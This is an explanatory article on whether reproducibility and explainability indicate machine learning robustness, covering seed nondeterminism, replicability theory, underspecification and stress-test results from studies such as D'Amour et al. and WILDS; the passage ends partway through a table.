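# Reproducibility and explainability as signals of machine learning robustness

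## What it means to call reproducibility and explainability signs of robustness

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of labelled data. Developers then test the model on data they held back, usually from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data). Once the model is in use, its inputs change. Lighting differs between sites, patients differ between hospitals, and attackers sometimes tamper with the input. Robustness is the ability to keep working through such changes, and models that lack it are called brittle.

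Measuring robustness directly requires labelled data from the changed conditions, which often does not exist because those conditions have not occurred yet. Researchers have therefore looked for properties that developers can check today and that might go along with robustness. Two candidates are reproducibility, meaning roughly that training or running the system again gives the same result, and explainability, meaning that people can find out why the model gave its output. *Machine Learning Robustness*, a primer by Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), presents both as "robustness indicators". Whether they indicate robustness depends on how all three terms are defined and on how often brittle models are also reproducible and explainable.

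### Robustness as a relation

People call a sensor or a bridge robust as if robustness belonged to the thing alone. For a model, the word needs more before anyone can test it. A general definition from the philosophy of machine learning runs like this: a target is robust to a modifier if interventions on the modifier, within a stated domain, change the target by no more than a stated tolerance. Write T for the target's value under the original conditions, T<sub>m</sub> for its value after someone sets the modifier to m, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. Then the target is robust if

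$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D$$

where d is some measure of distance. The target could be almost anything, including an explanation. Here it is the model's predictive performance, and the modifier is the source of the inputs.

The words "for every" make the definition strict. A driving model that copes with rain, dusk and glare but fails in fog is not robust over a domain that contains fog, however rarely fog occurs. The definition is also hypothetical, since it requires only that performance would hold up if somebody carried out the interventions. Fragility is similar, and people judge that a glass is fragile without dropping it. Indirect evidence can therefore be used to judge robustness, provided that somebody has established what the evidence correlates with.

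Ben Braiek and Khomh turn the general form into a working definition for deployed models: a model is robust if input variations within a specified domain of potential changes do not push its predictive performance below a permitted level. That level depends on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions can be allowed to lose much less accuracy than a spam filter. They also hold that good performance on new in-distribution data is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is necessary because a model that fails on such data has little performance to preserve.

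The simplest measure in the primer is a ratio: accuracy on the perturbed test set divided by accuracy on the clean one.

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an image classifier gets 92% of clean photographs right and 69% of the same photographs after software has added fog. Its score is 69/92, or 0.75. A second classifier gets 80% and 64%, for a better score of 0.80. Yet if the application requires at least 65% accuracy in fog, only the first classifier meets the working definition, which sets a minimum accuracy rather than measuring relative loss as the ratio does. For a set of perturbations, Ben Braiek and Khomh average the ratios, which can hide a collapse in accuracy under one of them.

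They also describe effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy one would expect from other models that do equally well on the original test. Shifted data comes from a source that differs from the training source, and many papers call it "out-of-distribution". If classifiers with 92% accuracy on clean photographs typically reach 66% in fog, the first classifier above is 3 points better than expected. This comparison matters for any proposed sign of robustness because a sign that only picks out models with high ordinary accuracy adds nothing to what developers have already measured.

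Natural shifts and adversarial perturbations are two kinds of input change, and robustness to each requires different evidence. Natural shifts arise without anyone intending harm, as when snow covers traffic signs but the training photographs showed no snow, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a virus mutates. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has chosen to make the model err. It can be noise too faint for a person to see that leads a model to label a harmless mole as malignant, or something as visible as a pair of sunglasses worn in front of a face recognition system. Because an attacker searches for a model's weak spots, while a natural shift may or may not hit them, a model can do well under one kind of change and badly under the other. A sign associated with resistance to attack therefore does not necessarily indicate robustness to natural shifts.

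### Three things called reproducibility

Researchers use the word "reproducible" even less consistently than "robust". In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and needed eight headings to cover their topics. For the core cases, they build on the terms of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. They call a result repeatable if the original team can obtain it again with its own code and data, reproducible if a different team can do so with the original code and data, and replicable if a different team gets a congruent result with different code, different data or both.

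Those distinctions depend on who does the work and with what materials, which matters when deciding whether to believe a published result. For a model's robustness, what changes between training runs matters more, and there are three cases to distinguish.

A developer can rerun the same code on the same data with the same random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the second run matches the first, the developer has controlled the randomness. But Raff and colleagues note that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical numbers, because different software and hardware can round the same arithmetic differently.

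A developer can also keep the same code and data and retrain the model with a new random seed. If the new result matches the original, it does not depend on arbitrary choices made at the start of training.

The developer can also draw a fresh training sample from the same source and train on that. A match then means that the result does not depend on which particular examples were in the training set. Theoretical work on this case places mathematical constraints on how much an algorithm's output may vary from sample to sample.

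"The same result" also needs a definition. It can mean that two models have identical weights, that they make the same prediction on every input, or only that they reach the same accuracy, which is a much weaker standard. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they err on different ones, so reproducing accuracy to within half a point is little evidence that a team has trained the same model twice.

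Robustness concerns what happens when the source of the data changes, and the source doesn't change in any of the three cases. Reproducibility can therefore count as evidence of robustness only if there is some further reason to connect the two.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods analyze a model from outside after it has been trained. A feature attribution scores each input feature by its influence on a prediction. For images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a heat map that shows which pixels mattered most. Researchers often use the input gradient as a feature attribution. It is the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input, so it measures how fast the output would change if one feature changed slightly. For a model that scores a loan applicant as 3 × income − 0.5 × debt, the gradient is 3 for income and −0.5 for debt for every applicant. In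 a neural network, the gradient generally differs from input to input.

Another approach is to fit a simpler model, such as a linear model or a short list of rules, that imitates the complex model either everywhere or only near one input. Researchers also inspect the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output, and try to work out what information those values carry and which of them produce the output.

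An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and not every explanation does. A stand-in model can closely match the original model's predictions while computing them quite differently, and a saliency map may look sensible to a doctor only because it highlights the part of the X-ray that the doctor would have examined.

### The argument for the two indicators

Ben Braiek and Khomh begin by saying that the engineering process that produces a model should have certain desirable properties in order to "prepare the grounds" for the desired level of robustness. On this wording, reproducibility and explainability help developers reach robustness. This claim about good practice is weaker than the claim that a reproducible or explainable model is probably robust. Similarly, a well-kept laboratory notebook helps researchers reach a correct result but is not much evidence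 that the result is correct. Ben Braiek and Khomh go further in the details of their argument, where they clearly mean some of their reasons as evidence of robustness.

They offer three reasons for reproducibility, each relying on a different one of the senses above. One is honest measurement. Without control of randomness, researchers may credit the setting they changed for an improvement that came from a hidden source of randomness. Raff and colleagues cite a replication of results in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the choice of seed and the scale of the rewards significantly altered how large the improvements appeared. This matters for robustness indirectly, because reproducibility helps developers interpret a robustness test but does not replace it. If a developer adds a defence against noise and accuracy on noisy images rises by two points, but changing the seed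 alone can move that accuracy by three, the developer does not know whether the defence works.

Ben Braiek and Khomh's second reason concerns new samples. They argue that if a procedure is likely to reach the same conclusions from two samples of the same distribution, the gap between its training error and its true error must be small, and the model probably does not depend on the quirks of one training set. Even if that inference holds, "true error" here means expected error on the same distribution, so the argument establishes only good in-distribution performance, which they themselves call necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

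A training procedure can produce the same rule every time, and that rule can still fail in use. Suppose that in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the other animals do not, and that the procedure learns the rule "call it a cow if more than half the pixels are green". Training again with a new seed, or on a thousand fresh photographs from the same farms, produces the same rule, which is also highly accurate on the test photographs. But the rule misses a cow photographed on a beach, because the green pixels are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use.

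The third reason is the most closely related to robustness because it is the first to involve changed inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite work that retrains a model several times with different seeds and compares the models on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary test data doesn't cover. They call differences between the models' outputs a "conservative indicator" of whether the training pipeline can produce a robust model. Retraining can reveal underspecification, where models with equal test accuracy behave differently on other inputs.

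When two models give different labels to one image, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of the stress inputs, their average error rate across the whole set is at least 10%, and a developer can know this without any correct labels. Agreement does not guarantee low error, because every retrained copy of the green-pixel rule gives the same wrong label to the cow on the beach. Reproducibility also describes the pipeline rather than the individual model in use, which may be one of the better or worse models the pipeline can return.

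The case for explainability starts from trust, because knowing the reasoning behind a prediction can determine whether people rely on it. But people can trust a brittle model, so the more relevant point for robustness is that explanations describe behaviour that an accuracy figure leaves out. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that if the explanations for new inputs differ from those for in-distribution inputs, the model may be making errors because the data has shifted. They add that saliency maps can guide adversarial noise towards the regions that influence the model most, and that testing methods can search for unusual inputs on which the model mistakenly relies on irrelevant regions.

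Explainability alone is not sufficient for robustness. The green-pixel rule is about as explainable as a model can be, since anyone can account for each of its decisions in one sentence, yet it is brittle. But anyone who reads that sentence can also foresee that the rule will fail on the beach photograph. The content of an explanation is therefore evidence about robustness, provided that the explanation is faithful and the reader knows which features ought to matter for the task. For cows this is easy. In a medical scan, it can be hard to tell whether a model is using a shortcut or has found a real sign of disease that radiologists do not use.

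Official guidance also lists these properties together, though mostly as separate requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements. The requirement for technical robustness and safety includes that systems be "accurate, reliable and reproducible", while explanations fall under transparency. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a page of project guidance, links the two properties directly, stating that if nobody can reproduce a result, its explainability may suffer, and so may trust in the system.

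The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Applicants should provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. They should also analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when training points change, labels contain errors or the random starting weights differ. Separate objectives cover the trained model's stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions, with test cases that include snow, fog, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs. Applicants who have demonstrated reproducible training must therefore still complete the robustness tests. The concept paper describes explainability as reinforcing the absence of unintended functions. EASA (2026), a conference paper for civil aviation authorities that followed the publication of a proposed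 third issue of the concept paper, still lists explainability separately from assurance (the theme that contains robustness testing) and calls the themes mutually supporting.

### What a signal has to do

How strongly a sign is tied to robustness depends on the share of robust models that pass the check and the share of brittle models that pass it. If every robust model passes, the sign is necessary, and a model that fails cannot be robust. If no brittle model passes, the sign is sufficient, and any model that passes is robust. The green-pixel rule already shows that neither passing a retraining check nor being explainable is sufficient. Most useful signs in any field are neither necessary nor sufficient. A sign is still informative if the two shares differ, and how informative it is depends on how much they differ.

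Suppose 90% of robust models and 60% of brittle models pass some consistency check (the figures are invented). If a developer runs the check on 200 models, half of them robust, 90 robust models and 60 brittle ones will pass. Of the 150 that pass, 60% are robust. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to only 60%, so the developer should still be unsure about it.

Failing the check is a fairly good reason for alarm, even though passing it is a poor reason for confidence. Fifty models fail, and 10 of them are robust, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is robust from 50% to 20%. Disagreement between retrained models showed the same asymmetry. Whether reproducibility indicates robustness and whether irreproducibility indicates brittleness are therefore separate questions that can have different answers.

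The probability that a model is robust after it passes a check also depends on the starting probability. If only one model in ten is robust, passing the same check raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. If 90% of robust models pass a check, a pass can raise the probability from 50% to 90% only if no more than 10% of brittle models pass. Some checks provide no evidence of robustness. When software removes every source of randomness, all models, robust or brittle, pass a rerun with the same seed, so a pass leaves the probability unchanged.

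Passing two weak checks can be stronger evidence of robustness than passing one, depending on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a second check, based on explanations, has the same pass rates as the first. If the two checks err independently, passing both raises the probability of robustness from 50% to 69%. If exactly the same models pass both, the second check adds nothing and the probability stays at 60%. The errors may not be independent, because a strong shortcut in the training data can make retrained models agree and also make their explanations consistent, in which case both checks miss the same failure.

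Researchers can also test a signal in different ways, each of which answers a different question. They can compare many models to see whether those with more consistent explanations, for example, perform better on shifted data. They can check whether a single model errs more often on inputs with odd explanations. Or they can change the training to make explanations more readable and see whether robustness rises. A positive result on one of these tests doesn't settle the others. For instance, consistent explanations and robustness might both come from a larger training set across many models, in which case forcing one model's explanations to be consistent would not make it more robust.

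Pass rates can also change once people rely on the check. If buyers require it, developers have a reason to adjust their models until they pass, and brittle models need the most adjustment. If the share of brittle models that pass rose from 60% to 90%, the same as for robust models, a pass would leave a 50% prior probability of robustness unchanged.

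## What fixed seeds and replicable learning guarantee

In the most literal sense, reproducibility means that running the same training code on the same data gives the same model, down to the last digit of every weight. By default this does not happen. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources of variation. These include the starting weights, the order of the data, random cropping or flipping of the images and, in some networks, dropout, which switches off random units during training. A seed controls all of these, but not the low-level libraries that do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), whose fastest routines can give slightly different results each time. With cuDNN, the library that Summers and Dinneen tested, a developer's only option is to turn this variation off, which makes the library's operations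 about 15% slower.

*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an auditable training run, explains that floating-point numbers have limited precision, so nearly every operation rounds its result. The order of the arithmetic therefore matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other.

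Many software frameworks have a deterministic mode, which makes every run on the same machine give the same result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says PyTorch's guarantee covers one release on one platform. *mlf-core* (2021), which presents a framework for deterministic training, found that training the same models on different hardware still gave different results with every deterministic setting switched on.

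Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, tried to make both training and explanations deterministic. They trained a small image classifier on 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They fixed the seeds of all the random number generators, with separate seeds for the image rotations and the dropout, and set three system variables to obtain deterministic behaviour. Repeated runs on the same machine gave the same accuracy and weights, but results differed between machines. After 90 passes through the data, accuracy was 84.9% on a GPU and 83.6% on a CPU, and the weights were completely different.

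They then used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a saliency map from a network's gradients, on a photograph of a chow, a breed of dog. The maps were reproducible on each machine but differed between machines. The model from the GPU identified the dog with a score of 88%, while the model from the processor called it a cat with a score of 76%. This shows that a team can confirm that a model's predictions and explanations repeat perfectly even when the model is wrong, though one photograph is not enough to rank the two models.

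A second network, a small version of the Xception architecture, trained deterministically only on CPUs. To make its training deterministic on a GPU, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich had to replace one type of layer and remove the connections that skip layers, and the result had little in common with the original. Pretrained networks behaved almost identically on all the machines tested. For one of them, the class probabilities listed for a GPU and a CPU differ by less than 0.0001. The large differences between machines therefore arose during training, where each rounding error feeds into the next update.

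Exact repetition across hardware has since become possible. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a low-precision training method that identifies which sums are exact in any order and uses exact routines for the rest. Training with this method gives bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than common 16-bit training.

### How far one bit spreads

A change as small as a rounding error can lead to a large difference in accuracy during training. Summers and Dinneen tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a 14-layer network deterministically, then changed the starting value of one first-layer weight by the smallest amount the number format allows (from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, for example) and trained again with everything else identical. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the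 data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three.

By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the models still differed. Over 100 runs with different one-bit changes, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average. When Summers and Dinneen let every source of randomness vary, including all the starting weights, pairs disagreed on 10.7%. A one-bit change didn't alter any of the test predictions of linear models, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make the predictions unstable.

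In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all noise from training and disturbed the weights once, at a chosen moment. Disturbing as little as one weight early in training reliably sent two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but the same disturbance later in training did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though in some cases more pre-training made language models less stable. Summers and Dinneen had found less difference between early and late training. Variability was nearly as high when they kept everything fixed for the first 50 passes and only then varied a seed. Their noise continued until training ended, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

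Fixing the seed removes variation by selecting one of the many models that the same procedure could have produced. Suppose a classifier's accuracy in fog ranges from 58% to 74% across seeds, and seed 1001 gives 73%. Anyone who reruns the code with seed 1001 gets 73% again and doesn't learn that another seed gives 58%.

Fixing the seed also may do little to make a comparison between two single training runs more reliable. If a developer adds a defence against noise and keeps the seed, the defence still changes the weights, and even a very small change can lead training to a different solution. The two runs may then differ about as much as runs with different seeds. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points across runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. A gap of at least half a point in either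 direction would arise by chance about one time in six. To find out whether the defence works, the developer has to train both versions several times and compare the averages. Exact repetition is still valuable for finding bugs and for audits in which an outsider reruns the training.

### The same output from fresh data

Ben Braiek and Khomh's argument draws on a much more demanding property from theoretical computer science. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call a randomized algorithm A ρ-reproducible if

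$$\Pr_{S_1,S_2,r}\left[A(S_1;r)=A(S_2;r)\right]\ge 1-\rho$$

Here S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> are independent samples from the same distribution, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, in effect its seed, which both runs share. If ρ is 0.05, two teams that collect their own data and use the same r get identical outputs at least 95% of the time. A learning algorithm's output is the whole trained classifier, so the classifiers themselves must be identical, not just equally accurate. Impagliazzo and colleagues later renamed the property "replicability" to fit the ACM's terms. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) uses that name and requires the inequality to hold for every distribution.

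Two samples rarely have exactly the same average, so a replicable algorithm has to discard detail. The basic method is rounding. Suppose two teams each use their own sample of 2,000 photographs to estimate the share of a farm's photographs that contain a cow, and they get 0.613 and 0.624. Both divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1 and report the midpoint of the cell that contains their estimate. The shared randomness sets the position of the first boundary, called the offset.

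| Shared offset | Cells containing the estimates | First team reports | Second team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.518–0.618 and 0.618–0.718 | 0.568 | 0.668 |
| 0.037 | 0.537–0.637 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 0.060 | 0.560–0.660 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

The teams disagree only if a boundary falls between their estimates, which happens with probability equal to the gap divided by the cell width, or 0.011/0.1 = 11%. The offset has to be random because nobody knows the true share in advance. If the boundaries were fixed at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the true share were exactly 0.6, the estimates would fall on different sides of 0.6 about half the time, however much data the teams collected.

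Replicability requires more data. Suppose each team's estimate has a 99% chance of lying within 0.005 of the truth. When both do, they differ by at most 0.01, so a rounding boundary falls between them at most 10% of the time. Adding 2% for the chance that either estimate falls outside that range gives ρ = 0.12. By the bound that Impagliazzo and colleagues use, each team needs about 106,000 photographs for this. The rounded answer can be off by 0.055, and a team that wanted that accuracy but not replicability would need only about 880 photographs. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that some extra data is unavoidable, since the required sample for estimates of this type grows in proportion to 1/ρ². They also use more elaborate rounding to train some classifiers replicably, including linear ones that separate two classes by a clear margin.

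### Why replicability implies generalisation

A classifier generalises if it does about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data. The proof that replicable algorithms produce such classifiers is short. A team trains on a sample S with randomness r and gets the classifier h. h may fit chance patterns in S, in which case its error on S is lower than its true error.

Now imagine a second run with the same r on a fresh sample, which gives the classifier h<sub>2</sub>. The second run never used S, so S can serve as an ordinary test set for h<sub>2</sub>. If S contains n examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, limits how misleading that test can be. The probability that the true error of h<sub>2</sub> exceeds its error on S by ε or more is at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Because the algorithm is replicable,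 h and h<sub>2</sub> are the same classifier with probability at least 1 − ρ, so the same limit applies to h unless the two runs happen to differ. Nobody has to carry out the second run. Write R(h) for the true error, R̂<sub>S</sub>(h) for the error on the training sample, and δ for the accepted risk that S is misleading. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ − δ,

$$R(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

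With 10,000 training examples, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the training error with probability at least 94%. This limits the gap between the two errors, but both can still be large. A replicable classifier that is wrong on 40% of its training examples may be wrong on 41.5% of new ones.

### From the training distribution to shifted data

The proof fails for shifted data at the step that treats S as a test set. If "true error" meant error on photographs taken at beaches, a sample of farm photographs would not be a fair test, and Hoeffding's inequality would not apply.

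This problem remains even though the definition must hold for every distribution. Two teams that train on farm photographs will usually get the same model as each other, and so will two teams that train on beach photographs, though perhaps a different model from the farm teams'. We can't infer from this how the farm model performs on beach photographs. Replicability can also depend on the source of the data. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) studies rules that determine whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to find such a rule, may not be replicable on distributions far from uniform, so a successful replicability check on one data source may not hold for another.

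In an appendix, Bun and colleagues consider samples from two close but different distributions. A guarantee that covers every replicable algorithm weakens quickly in this setting. Suppose the two teams' sources are the same except that one in a hundred of the second team's photographs comes from a new camera. The chance that 1,000 photographs include none from that camera is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%, so the second team almost certainly has data that the original guarantee does not cover. A particular algorithm may be much less sensitive to the change. In the cow-counting example, the new camera can change the true share by at most 0.01, which adds no more than about 10 percentage points to the risk that the teams' answers differ. In both cases, the guarantee covers only whether the two teams' outputs match.

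An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly replicable (ρ = 0), whether it always answers "not a cow" or always returns the green-pixel rule. An algorithm that learns from data can also return the green-pixel rule almost every time. Suppose it compares that rule with one based on the animal's shape and keeps whichever makes fewer errors on the training sample. On the farms, the green-pixel rule is right 99% of the time and the shape rule 95%, because fences hide some of the cows. With 2,000 training photographs, the chance that the shape rule makes fewer errors is less than one in a billion. Practically every team therefore gets the green-pixel rule, which misses the cow on the beach.

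If both rules were 97% accurate on the farms, the algorithm's choice between them would depend on the sample, and different teams would often get different rules. The algorithm would be less replicable, but each team would have a reasonable chance of getting the rule that works at the beach. In this example, making the shortcut more reliable in the training data makes the algorithm more replicable and its output more brittle.

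The seed experiment that Ben Braiek and Khomh cite for this property fixes the sample and varies the randomness, whereas the definition fixes the randomness and varies the sample. An algorithm can pass either test and fail the other. In the cow-counting example, the teams agree on 0.587 with one offset and on 0.610 with another, so the rounding that makes them agree also makes their answer depend on the seed. An algorithm that reports the plain average uses no randomness, so on a fixed sample it gives the same answer with every seed, but its answer changes with almost every new sample.

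Impagliazzo and colleagues leave open whether ideas similar to their rounding could help to design algorithms that are robust to distribution shift. For ordinary neural networks, identical output is too strict a standard to be a useful sign of robustness. A fresh training sample changes far more than one bit, so given Summers and Dinneen's results, two networks trained on different samples will almost never match, whether they are robust or brittle. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) studies weaker versions of replicability. One of them, pointwise replicability, requires only that the two models probably agree on any single input chosen in advance. This version applies to unusual inputs, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, but two copies of the green-pixel rule also satisfy it.

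## Retraining with different random seeds and comparing the models under stress

When many models fit the training data equally well, the random seed can determine which one a developer gets. Suppose a model receives readings x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> from two sensors and predicts w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. In the training data, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and the correct answer y are always equal. The prediction is then (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)x<sub>1</sub>, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (−3, 4), fits perfectly.

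Which pair comes out depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For the squared error on one example,

$$L=\tfrac12\big((w_1+w_2)x_1-x_1\big)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=(w_1+w_2-1)\,x_1^2$$

The slopes are equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings the sum w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> to 1 and leaves the difference w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> at its starting value.

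Suppose someone later wires the second sensor backwards, so that x<sub>2</sub> = −x<sub>1</sub> while the correct answer is still x<sub>1</sub>. The prediction becomes (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)x<sub>1</sub>, so the weights affect it only through their difference, which training never changed.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction on training data | Prediction after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
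| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | x<sub>1</sub> | 0.4x<sub>1</sub> |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | x<sub>1</sub> | −0.4x<sub>1</sub> |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | x<sub>1</sub> | 0 |

The model that started at (0.3, −0.1) still predicts the right sign, although its values are too small, while the one that started at (−0.1, 0.3) gets the sign wrong every time. No test on data from the original source could have told the two models apart.

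Always starting from zero removes the randomness. Every run then ends at (0.5, 0.5), on this sample or a fresh one, so the procedure is repeatable and also replicable in the sense of Impagliazzo and colleagues. But after the flip, the model predicts 0 for every input. If each run instead draws both starting weights from the same distribution, about half of all seeds give a model that keeps the right sign. A developer who retrains a few times and tests the models on some flipped inputs will probably see them disagree.

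D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on in-distribution data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

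### The retraining protocol

Nobody can write down the whole set of equally good models for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They retrain the model several times, changing only something that ought not to matter, usually the random seed, and confirm that the retrained models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. They then run all the models on stress tests chosen for the application. A stress test may compare subgroups within the ordinary test data or use shifted data, such as photographs with simulated snow. It may also change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman" in a sentence, to see whether the output changes.

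If the stress results vary between seeds, D'Amour and colleagues compare that variation with the variation in ordinary accuracy. They also check whether ordinary accuracy predicts stress performance, because if it did, a developer could choose the better models using the ordinary test. Finally, they look for evidence that the models differ systematically, since any finite test would produce some variation by chance. A handful of seeds produces only a few of the models that the pipeline could return, so the protocol can miss real differences.

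Most stress tests need labels, but the original labels often still apply, since a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after software adds snow. Average accuracy on the snowy photographs then measures robustness to snow directly, so an indirect sign seems unnecessary. Retraining can still show that one model's stress score may not hold for the next model from the same pipeline, which gives some reason to suspect that untested behaviour varies too.

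One of the case studies uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned (trained further) 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from the same weights, already trained on 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the retrained models in brackets.

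| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varies more than 20 times as much across the ResNet-50 models on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images is little help in finding the models that cope best, because its correlations with accuracy on each corruption were all compatible with zero. The correlations between accuracy on one corruption and another were also compatible with zero, so a developer who keeps the seed that does best on pixelated images has no reason to expect it to do best on blurred ones.

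Another case study concerns a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies with different random seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) could explain part of this, but the difference remained in a test that accounted for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease) on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera would thus have received different risk estimates depending on the seed.

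### Failures that all the retrained models share

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the shortcut improves accuracy on data from the training source. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions that worried them. Any pipeline that rewards accuracy on such images will favour the ink, whatever the seed, just as almost every team that trained on the farm photographs got the green-pixel rule.

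D'Amour and colleagues stress the variation between models because identically trained models should share the same defects if structural failure were the only cause. But their ImageNet results also show a large failure shared by all 50 ResNet-50 models. Pixelation lowers the models' average accuracy by 56 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. Even a model two standard deviations above average would classify only about a quarter of the pixelated images correctly.

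A pipeline can vary more across seeds and still be more robust. On images with altered contrast, the accuracy of BiT models varies more than twice as much as that of ResNet-50 models, but it is also 37 points higher. The ResNet-50 models do so poorly on those images that their accuracy has little room to vary.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained vision models to judge whether two objects in an image are the same, then tested them on kinds of objects that were not in the training data. Their best model, a transformer fine-tuned on random squiggles, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the new kinds of objects with four of five seeds and did much worse with the other. The configuration with the second-best results on new objects did poorly with two of five seeds, and no other configuration showed this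 split between good and bad seeds. A transformer fine-tuned on photographs of real objects scored a median of 50% on squiggles, which is no better than guessing. In this study, only the pipelines that could produce a robust model were sensitive to the seed.

*WILDS* provides the most direct evidence against a general link between shifted data and large spreads. It is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained at least three models on each. The table shows four of the datasets, with standard deviations in brackets. Each dataset has its own performance measure, and higher is better.

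| Task | What changes | In-distribution score | Score on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Identify a genetic change from cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 (0.2) | 29.9 (0.4) |
| Complete program code | Code repository | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) |

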